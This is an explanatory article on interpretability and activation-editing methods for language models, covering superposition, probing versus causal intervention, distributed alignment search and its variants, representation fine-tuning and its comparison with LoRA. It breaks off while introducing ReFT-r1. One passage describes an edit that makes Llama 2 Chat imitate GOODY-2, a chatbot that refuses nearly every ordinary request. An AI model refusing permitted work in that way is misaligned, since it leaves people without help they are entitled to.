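# Representation fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders as tools for intervening on language model activations

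## Hidden activations and what an intervention on them can show

A language model predicts what comes next in a text by computing a long series of vectors (lists of numbers), called activations or hidden representations. In an intervention, a researcher changes one of these vectors while the model runs and observes the effect on the output. Representation fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders are two ways of deciding which change to make. Representation fine-tuning learns a small edit from examples of a wanted behaviour. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a large dictionary of directions without using labels, and the researcher then has to find out what each direction does. Both methods depend on assumptions about how activations hold information, and researchers using either need a way to tell what a successful edit shows.

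### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced representation fine-tuning, uses n for the number of tokens in the prompt, m for the number of layers, and d for the number of entries in each vector. Each layer produces one vector per token, and each of these vectors is called an activation. The model turns the last token's activation at the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

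Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input, and "writes" to the stream by adding its result back. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while the feed-forward (MLP) layers between them work on each token separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit made at a middle layer can still reach the output.

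The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single dimension has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically.

### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Single coordinates are more likely to be meaningful in MLP layers, because these layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, or neuron, separately, which sets the coordinates apart from other directions. In vision models, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that this seems to be rare in language models. Most neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated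 things.

One response is to look at directions instead of coordinates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") has its own direction in activation space, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The hypothesis covers only how feature values combine into the activation, so the model's computation of those values from the text can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

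How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is less settled than its popularity suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have already refuted the strong form. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, for instance. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Whether a feature looks linear also depends a lot on how the experimenter defines it. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model of the board game Othello, the classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white, but 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues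 conclude that a claim of linearity only makes sense for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and it means the hypothesis supports the general use of linear methods much less than many papers assume.

Directions also help to explain polysemantic neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere somewhat, so when one is active, others appear to be slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks, including one trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when most features were active most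 of the time, but it began to store extra ones, in directions that were not all perpendicular, when each feature was rare. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the network's nonlinear output step can filter out the small errors that remain. Elhage and colleagues say they don't know how much of this carries over to real models. In the same toy setting, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that the number of represented features rises continuously with the network's width until every feature is represented.

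There is now some theory about how much room superposition gives. Take m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, compare two cases:

- If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover the features. This is a classical result from compressed sensing.
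- If each feature has to be recoverable by a linear readout, on the order of k²·log m dimensions suffice, and the number needed is almost as large.

In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is plausible on these grounds. But linear readout is an additional requirement, and the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once.

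### Reading a concept and writing it

The same paper distinguishes between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector, a distinction that matters for every method that edits activations. The representation vector is added to the activation when the feature is present, while the dot product of the probe vector with the activation measures the feature. The two vectors can differ. To measure a feature accurately, its probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features.

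Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. As a made-up numerical example, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a two-dimensional activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) then measures "cat" perfectly, since it gives 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second, and the probe (0, 1) measures "happy" in the same way. If someone tries to increase "cat" by adding the cat probe to the activation, the "cat" reading rises by 2, but the "happy" reading falls by 1. Adding (1, 0) would have raised "cat" and left "happy" unchanged, so the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor direction for changing it.

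A probe is usually a small classifier, normally linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it to produce the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model refusing a harmful request. Activations at one layer might predict refusal very well without causing it, because something else encoded at an earlier layer influences both those activations and the refusal. Only changing the activation and measuring the refusal rate can show whether the activation causes refusal. Confusing prediction with causation is common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half as claiming more than the evidence supported.

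### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Even a real intervention can answer several different questions, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

To test whether part of an activation is necessary for a behaviour, a researcher removes it and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The researcher can remove it by setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or replacing it with its value from a prompt where the behaviour doesn't occur. To test whether the part is sufficient, the researcher adds it to a run that lacks the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour appears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these two experiments "noising" and "denoising". Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean one to see what behaviour is lost, and denoising copies them from clean to corrupted to see what behaviour is restored.

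The two tests can give conflicting results. If two components each supply the right answer independently, removing either one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, although either alone is sufficient. If the answer depends on both together, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would misjudge one of these cases. Joshi and colleagues define necessity more strictly, as whether the output on a particular prompt would have been different without the component, which an average over many prompts can't establish. Experimental papers mostly use the looser sense, in which a component is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour on the prompts tested.

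An intervention is specific if it changes only what it should. Without a check for specificity, the other two tests are too easy to pass. Replacing a whole layer with noise will destroy almost any behaviour, and copying in the complete internal state of another run will produce almost any behaviour, but neither result gives much evidence about where the model represents a particular concept. Partly for this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends adding control interventions on unrelated states and checking that the effect holds on new examples.

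### Swapping Paris for Tokyo

The basic experiment for these questions is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on a source input, saves an activation, then runs the model on a base input and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for whether interpretability methods can separate an entity's attributes, uses cities as an example. The source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city", and the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", which the model would normally complete with "Europe". In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the entire vector at the "Paris" token, at some layer, with the "Tokyo" vector from the same layer. If the output becomes "Asia", the "Tokyo" vector carried something that later layers used to arrive at the continent.

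Unlike adding noise or setting activations to a constant, swapping inserts a value that the model produces on some input. *MIB*, another interpretability benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), emphasises this advantage, but the value may still not fit the new context. The choice of source also matters, because if the source had been Madrid, the output would have been "Europe" whether or not the swap had any effect.

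But "Asia" is weak evidence that the vector stores the continent. The vector might only store which city this is, and later layers might derive the continent from that. For example, if each city name is a single token, swapping the embeddings at the model's input is the same as typing "Tokyo" into the prompt. The model would still output "Asia", but the result would show nothing about how it represents continents.

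The way to find out is to ask about something else. Make the same replacement in the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the intervention had changed only the continent, the output should still be "French". Replacing the whole vector replaces the language along with the continent, the country and everything else the vector holds about the city, so one would expect "Japanese". Huang and colleagues turn this into two scores:

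- Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the source's value.
- Iso is the share of cases in which the other attributes keep their original values.

Their overall score is the average of the two. In the idealised case, a whole-vector swap that carries over everything scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, for an average of 0.5. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5. To do better, a method has to find a part of the activation that carries the continent but not the language. One way to attempt this is to exchange only a subspace of the vector. A perfect score may be impossible because a model might not keep the two attributes separate, which Huang and colleagues would count as a finding about the model.

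### Steering vectors

Interchange needs a source input for every edit. A researcher can avoid this by using a steering vector, a fixed vector v that is added to the activation, whatever the input, to push the output towards a concept. The edit replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the output away from the concept.

The simplest way to find v is to take a difference in means. You run the model on prompts that show the concept (polite requests, say) and prompts that don't, record the activation at a chosen layer and position, average within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. This is like the older method of subtracting "woman" from "man" to get a gender direction, but with many examples instead of one pair. Ideally the examples come in pairs that differ only in the concept, as in the account of concept directions in *I Predict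 Therefore I Am* (2025). Averaging cancels out random variation across the prompts but keeps any systematic difference between the two sets, so if the polite requests are also longer, v will partly represent length.

Researchers mostly determine where to add the vector by experiment. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, steering tends to work best in the middle layers. One of these studies covered behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy in a 28-layer model, and the fifteenth layer worked best. The theory meant to explain linear structure applies only to the final layer, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch.

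If adding the vector v to a model's activations reliably makes the output polite, v is sufficient to produce politeness under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues call this a control handle, but they stop short of saying that the model represents politeness along v. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and adding v may work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Testing whether v is necessary requires a different edit, such as removing each activation's component along v and checking whether politeness goes away.

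Difference in means, distributed alignment search and representation fine-tuning all start from something the researcher has already specified. Difference in means uses labelled examples of a named concept to find where to push the activations. The other two start from a stated variable or a wanted behaviour and use training to learn where and how to edit. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary from activations without a target concept, and researchers then examine what a given entry responds to and how changing it affects the output.

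## How distributed alignment search finds the subspace that carries a variable

Replacing the whole "Paris" vector with the "Tokyo" vector changes the continent, the language and every other attribute at once. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a part of the vector that changes only one attribute when it is replaced. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher specifies the algorithm and works out what it would output if one of its intermediate quantities had a different value. Gradient descent then searches for a subspace that makes the network produce the same output when its contents are swapped.

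### The algorithm comes first

The researcher writes the algorithm as a high-level causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. For two-digit addition, one candidate is the school method, which adds the ones digits to get the last digit of the answer and a carry of 0 or 1, then adds the carry to the two tens digits. The language model is also a causal model, but a much larger one whose variables are activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the language model if intervening on a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the language model. An alignment specifies which part matches which variable.

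Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with the base input 17+25 and the source input 30+47. In the base, 7+5 makes 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, 0+7 makes 7, so the carry is 0. Running the algorithm on the base with the carry set to 0 leaves the last digit at 2 and makes the tens digit 1+2+0 = 3, which gives 32. This result differs from both 42, which an edit with no effect would leave, and 77, which copying the source's whole answer would give. If exchanging part of the activation makes the language model output 32, that is evidence that this part functions as the carry.

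The choice of pairs matters. A source whose carry was also 1 would be uninformative, as Madrid was for the continent of Paris, because exchanging the variable wouldn't change the expected answer. Pairs also have to distinguish between rival variables. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source labels them P to S and the second is correct. Exchanging the position should give "B", and exchanging the letter should give "Q". If both prompts used A to D, both exchanges should give "B", so the result wouldn't show which variable had been exchanged. Mueller and colleagues also drop every pair in which the model gets either input wrong, since their algorithms aren't meant to explain mistakes.

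DAS requires a hypothesis about which variable to look for. Geiger and colleagues say that researchers need at least a partial causal model of the task and a way to generate inputs that differ in the variable's value. DAS doesn't propose new variables, so a researcher studying arithmetic who never thinks of a carry variable won't discover one this way.

### Exchanging directions instead of neurons

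Earlier work on causal abstraction matched each variable to a group of neurons and tried one group after another. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network computes the logical AND of two binary inputs. Its two hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the neurons' values exceeds 1.8, which is correct for every input. The algorithm to be matched to the network has one variable for each input.

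With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting the first variable to its source value should change the output from "false" to "true". The hidden neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The alignment fails although the network stores both inputs exactly. But if we first rotate the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, their coordinates are the original inputs. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

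In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The original method rotates both activations with a square matrix, swaps some of the coordinates, and rotates back. Only the directions being swapped affect the result, so later work, including *ReFT* and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), keeps just those. For a subspace of rank r, the edited activation is

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

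Here b is the base activation and s is the source activation, each with d entries. R is an r × d matrix whose rows are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Rb and Rs are the coordinates of the two activations within the subspace, and Rᵀ turns the difference between these coordinates back into a vector with d entries. The result matches the source inside the subspace and the base in every direction perpendicular to it.

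For example, take three dimensions and a subspace of rank 1, with

- b = (1, 2, 3)
- s = (5, 0, 1)
- R = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The projections are Rb = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and Rs = 3.0. Multiplying their difference, 0.8, by Rᵀ gives (0.48, 0.64, 0). Adding this to b gives the edited vector, (1.48, 2.64, 3), whose projection onto R is 3.0, the same as the source's. The edit doesn't change the components perpendicular to R, so the third entry is still 3 and the component along (0.8, −0.6, 0) is still −0.4.

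The rows need length 1 for the edit to have the right size. With R = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which is twice as long, the same formula would move b four times as far and overshoot the source. Any orthonormal set of r vectors spanning the same subspace gives the same edit, so one shouldn't read a meaning into a single row of R.

### Training R and scoring the result

The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a rank r, and starts from a random R. For each training pair, the researcher carries out an interchange intervention in which the edited vector replaces b. The algorithm supplies the target output y, which is 32 in the addition example. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

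L(R) = −Σ log p(y | base input, with b replaced by b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb))

where the sum runs over the training pairs. Gradient descent changes only R, under a constraint that keeps its rows orthonormal, and the language model's own weights stay fixed. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Geiger and colleagues run it from three random starting points and keep the best. Someone who doesn't know where to look has to repeat all this for each candidate location. Mueller and colleagues do so for every layer and a few token positions that they choose by hand.

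The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of exchanges after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. The researcher should measure it on pairs not used in training. A score of 1.00 means complete agreement, but the baseline varies by task. If the variable only determines whether the output is "yes" or "no", a random subspace may score about 0.5.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to decide whether "(A and B) or C" is true. They then used DAS to search for a subspace carrying the final answer and found one in a middle layer with an IIA of about 0.78. To interpret this score, they sorted the inputs into groups within which the exchanges nearly always worked. In the main group, "A and B" was false in almost every case, so the answer was the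 same as C. A subspace that tracked only C would therefore pass the test there, even though it did not carry the full answer. An average over all inputs hides this partial match. Li and colleagues used the groups to work out which variables their first hypothesis had left out.

### Equality and entailment

The main experiment in Geiger and colleagues' paper used a small feed-forward network, not a language model. The network received four objects as vectors and had to determine whether the first pair and the second pair had the same relation, equal or unequal. For (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) the answer is true, and for (A, B, C, C) it is false. The natural algorithm checks whether the two objects in each pair are equal and then compares the results. The network reached 100% accuracy, but it might have used a different algorithm.

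For each of three hypotheses about the network's intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues trained a rotation on 640,000 examples. In the first hidden layer, the hypothesis with both equalities as variables reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. The best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to individual neurons gave 0.73. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, never exceeded 0.52 in that layer. The score of 1.00 used eight dimensions for each equality, which together filled the 16-dimensional layer, but two dimensions each were enough for 0.97. These scores come from the training pairs, so they show that a good rotation exists but are weaker evidence that it generalises. Geiger and colleagues also tracked accuracy on unseen pairs.

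The researchers then searched inside the subspace for the first equality to see whether it contained a smaller subspace that stored the first object's identity. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.51, which is chance. The network seems to have computed the relation and stored it separately from the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word. For example, talking to someone "in a taxi" implies talking to someone "in a car", and a negation reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm had one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was again 1.00. But the subspace for the relation between the words contained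 smaller subspaces for the words themselves, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The larger subspace therefore held a record of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than a stored judgement that "taxi" implies "car".

A high IIA shows that, on the tested inputs, swapping the subspace's content changes the output as swapping the named variable would. But the subspace may store the information needed to compute the variable rather than its value. For example, the "Tokyo" vector might encode the city, and later layers might derive the continent from it. Checking for this requires a separate test, which Geiger and colleagues ran.

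Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on frozen networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. The search couldn't raise IIA at all in small networks, but IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take the experiment as a check that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for wide networks seems less reassuring, because a large enough space can contain directions that push the output the right way even in a network that has learned nothing.

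### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS leaves the rank r to the researcher. An activation with 1,024 entries allows 1,024 possible ranks, and trying only a few risks missing the right one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this choice with a variant called Boundless DAS. It learns a full square rotation Q together with a mask m, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. The edited activation is

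Qᵀ((1 − m) ∘ Qb + m ∘ Qs)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A coordinate with a mask value of 1 comes from the source, one with 0 comes from the base, and anything in between gives a blend. Two learned boundaries, l and u, determine the mask. Its value at coordinate k is

sigmoid((k − l)/β) · sigmoid((u − k)/β)

which is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. At first β is large and the edges are soft, so gradient descent can move them. During training β shrinks and the edges sharpen. For the final evaluation Wu and colleagues round the mask to zeros and ones, at which point the edit is the same as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), with R made up of the selected rows of Q.

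Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They instructed Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms for the task. All four solve it perfectly, so we can't tell them apart by their answers.

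| Intermediate variable in the algorithm | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two variables: above the lower bound, and below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the price range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself, as a single value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gap is larger than the difference in raw scores, because the two weaker hypotheses also have a higher baseline. The score of 0.90 exceeds Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, which can happen when an exchange puts the model into a better state than its own run had produced. The boundary variables scored high at only a few locations. Their scores peaked around layer 10, shortly after the price, and were high again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the boundaries at the earlier location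 and then copies the results to where it produces its answer.

They also checked whether the alignments held up on other prompts. An alignment trained only on prices from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars reached an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on prices from 2.51 to 5.51. The two-boundary alignment fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and it also scored 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These are probably the most convincing results in the paper. On a LLaMA model with random weights, Boundless DAS still reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, but that alignment fell to zero on every transfer test. A moderately high IIA can therefore be an accident, and testing on new kinds of prompt can expose it.

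The successful alignments used 5–10% of the activation's dimensions for each variable. This is a small fraction, as Wu and colleagues say, but with 4,096 dimensions it comes to roughly 200–400, which is a lot for a single yes-or-no value. The subspace may well hold other information too.

According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% would show that the algorithm correctly describes the network's causal structure, though other algorithms might also describe it correctly. A low score is much less conclusive, because the researcher may not have thought of the right algorithm, or the model may store the variable in a form that no linear subspace captures. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable map could in principle replace the rotation, and *Parasite Features* (2026) defines the alignment more generally, as a learned one-to-one map. More flexible maps can find more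 kinds of structure, but they also make it easier for an exchange to succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Boundless DAS hasn't replaced the original method. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how models choose pronouns, still lists the manual search over subspace sizes as a requirement of standard DAS.

### Choosing the position automatically

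Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automated the choice of token position. Their method uses a hypernetwork, a second network whose output determines how to carry out the intervention. It receives a short description such as "the country of a city", and it has access to the language model's activations on both prompts. With the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it works in three steps:

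1. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and selects "nna" (the end of "Vienna") and "Paris".
2. It outputs a vector v and uses it to reflect a shared starting matrix R′, which gives R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv). A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of R stay orthonormal.
3. It exchanges the resulting subspace between the two tokens, and the language model completes the prompt with "France".

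With HyperDAS, the researcher still has to choose the layer. On the RAVEL benchmark with Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 out of 100 across Cause and Iso, while the previous best method scored 76.0. That method was a version of DAS trained on several causal criteria at once, and it always intervenes on the last token of the entity's name. For one attribute that Sun and colleagues measured, training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation.

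A more powerful search also has more ways to pass the test without finding the variable. Suppose the aim is to change the country, but the question in the base prompt is about the language. A hypernetwork that receives the question as input can learn to leave the activations alone whenever the question and the target don't match, which would give it a high Iso score without separating country from language. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the question from the hypernetwork. They also penalised solutions that spread one source token over several base tokens, and allowed only one-to-one pairings in the final evaluation.

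For names made of three tokens, the best version of HyperDAS usually read from the last token in the source prompt but wrote to the second-last token in the base prompt. This is awkward, because one would expect to read and write a variable in the same place if it sits at a particular location. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that had to treat the two prompts alike, the average score fell to 76.9, barely above the older method. Nearly all of the drop came from verbs, one of the five categories. On cities, the symmetric version scored slightly higher than the unrestricted one, 83.9 against 82.4, so the improvement in at least that category doesn't depend on reading in one place and writing in another.

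## How representation fine-tuning learns an edit

In distributed alignment search (DAS), training determines where to edit an activation, and a second run of the model supplies the new content. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) learns both the location and the content of the edit. It needs no source input or hypothesised algorithm, only example prompts paired with the outputs the researcher wants. This makes ReFT an easy way to adapt a model, but it also makes a successful edit weaker evidence about how the unedited model works.

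### From an exchanged value to a learned one

*ReFT* keeps the form of the DAS edit but replaces the source's coordinates, Rs, with a value that a small linear function computes from the activation itself. The main version is LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), which turns an activation h into

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is still an r × d matrix with orthonormal rows, which span the subspace. W is also an r × d matrix, but its rows don't have to be orthonormal. b now stands for r learned numbers instead of the base activation. Training changes R, W and b but not the language model's weights.

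Suppose h = (1, 2, 3) and R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as before, with W = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0.5. The current coordinate, Rh, is 2.2. The learned target is Wh + b = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the coordinate must rise by 1.3. Multiplying 1.3 by Rᵀ gives (0.78, 1.04, 0), and the edited activation is (1.78, 3.04, 3). As in DAS, the edit changes only the component of h along R. But the target depends on the third entry of h, even though the edit doesn't change that entry. If the third entry had been 0, the target would have been 0.5, and the same trained edit would have moved the activation in the opposite direction, to (−0.02, 0.64, 0).

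Simpler edits are special cases of this formula. If W equals R, Wh and Rh cancel, and the edit just adds the steering vector Rᵀb to h. If W is zero, the edit sets the coordinates to b for every input.

There is also a variant called DiReFT,

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

which drops the orthonormal rows and the subtraction of Rh, and so trains faster. Mathematically, LoReFT and DiReFT cover the same set of edits. A LoReFT edit is a DiReFT edit with W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R, and one can rewrite any DiReFT edit as a LoReFT edit of the same rank. Any difference in performance must therefore come from how well each form trains.

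*ReFT* compares several forms of edit on arithmetic word problems, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. LoReFT and two close variants that kept a full matrix W had average accuracies between 42.4% and 42.9%, and DiReFT, with its own training settings, scored 40.6%. The orthonormal subspace that LoReFT takes from DAS therefore seems to contribute little to its performance. Adding a fixed vector gave 31.3%, and setting the coordinates to a constant gave 37.1%, but these two forms had half as many parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

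### Where to edit and what to train on

In ReFT, an intervention consists of a function that maps an activation to a new one, plus the token positions and layer where the function applies. A ReFT is a set of these interventions, and no two of them may edit the same position at the same layer.

For a prompt x and a wanted output y of m tokens, training minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, with the edits in place)

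where the sum runs over the m output tokens. At each step the model sees the correct earlier tokens and has to predict the next one. DAS minimises the same kind of loss, but in ReFT the target is whatever the examples contain. For classification with models such as RoBERTa, which don't generate text, training also fits a small classifier on top.

LoReFT edits activations only at prompt tokens, usually the first few and the last few. These edits affect the generated tokens only through the model's attention to the edited prompt tokens. The number of edited tokens is fixed, so the extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

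The researcher still has to make several choices by trial and error, and *ReFT* gives some advice on each:

- **Positions.** Editing a single token always did worse than editing several, but editing too many slowed training down.
- **Layers.** Editing every layer is a good starting point, and one can then remove layers to save parameters.
- **Rank.** A rank of 4 is a reasonable first try. Higher ranks often bring no improvement.
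- **Sharing.** Using the same function for the prefix and suffix tokens halves the parameters and can even improve results.

R and W each have rd entries and b has r, so an intervention has 2rd + r parameters, or 32,772 for r = 4 and d = 4,096. An edit of this size, applied at layer 15 to only the last prompt token, made Llama 2 Chat imitate GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request and gives a reason for it. The edit was trained in less than 30 seconds on five questions, such as "What's 2+2?", paired with GOODY-2's replies. Asked whether people find poodles or doodles cuter, the edited model warned against swaying opinions and called the question a matter of personal preference. The evidence is a few sample outputs rather than a measurement, but it suggests that an edit can need little data.

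### LoRA and the results of 2024

The main competitor was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes weights instead of activations. It keeps an original weight matrix M fixed and adds a trainable product AB, where A is d × r and B is r × e for a matrix with d inputs and e outputs. The layer then uses M + AB wherever it used M, so LoRA affects every token, including the generated ones. After training, one can store M + AB as a single matrix, so the model runs as fast as before. A ReFT edit has to stay a separate step, and in one measurement, rank-8 edits at ten layers added about 0.05 seconds to generating 256 tokens.

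On a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 LoRA update has 32,768 parameters, almost the same as one LoReFT intervention of the same rank. LoReFT's savings must therefore come from using lower ranks or editing fewer places, and they were large. Across its experiments, LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. *ReFT* reports these scores:

| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, average accuracy on eight datasets | LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 80.2 |
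| | LLaMA 13B | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic word problems, average accuracy on four datasets | LLaMA 7B | 46.9 | 42.6 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions, win rate against an older OpenAI model | Llama 2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 |
| Language understanding (GLUE), average score | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 |

The LoRA scores come from earlier papers that used shorter training runs. Matching that training length lowered LoReFT's commonsense score on LLaMA 7B only from 80.2 to 79.5, so extra training doesn't explain its lead.

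The arithmetic results are worse. With the 7B model, LoReFT solved 26.0% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while LoRA solved 37.5%. *ReFT* suggests that these problems are harder in general, and that an edit to the prompt loses influence as the output gets longer, which matters here because the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did well on the instruction-following test, which also calls for long answers.

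### What later work found

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested ReFT on steering, where the edit must make the model bring a named concept into its answers. The usual benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), rates how well steered text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, each from 0 to 2, and then combines the three ratings.

By this measure, LoReFT works well on small models and badly on larger ones. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared it with a single trained steering vector. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with concepts from layer 20, LoReFT's best score was 0.805 and the vector's was 0.606. On Gemma 3 27B, LoReFT never exceeded 0.436, while the vector reached 1.269. They note that a longer search over training settings might have helped LoReFT. Longer outputs may also have hurt it,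 because LoReFT edits only the prompt, while the vector also acts on every generated token. They allowed the Gemma 3 models 768 tokens and the Gemma 2 models only 128.

Editing only the prompt can still work on large models. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) added a trained vector to just four prompt tokens, the first two and the last two. On Qwen2.5-32B this scored 1.10, compared with 0.98 for a vector added to every token. Editing the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but lowered the overall score because answer quality fell.

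The main advantage of a prompt-only edit is that it harms the model's performance less. Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B towards various concepts while it solved a condensed version of GSM8K. The model got 97% right without steering, about 7% with a vector on every token, and 78–79% with the four-token edit. That is still a large drop in accuracy for getting the model to mention a concept. When the prompt was about 1,000 tokens long, the four-token edit steered the two Gemma models more weakly than the full-sequence vector did, but it steered Qwen more strongly.

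### ReFT-r1 uses one direction to detect and to steer

LoReFT can change behaviour, but it gives no way to tell whether a concept is present in a text. ReFT-r1 (rank-1 ReFT), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced along with AxBench, learns a single vector w of length 1 that should do both. For each token i, the detection score is

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

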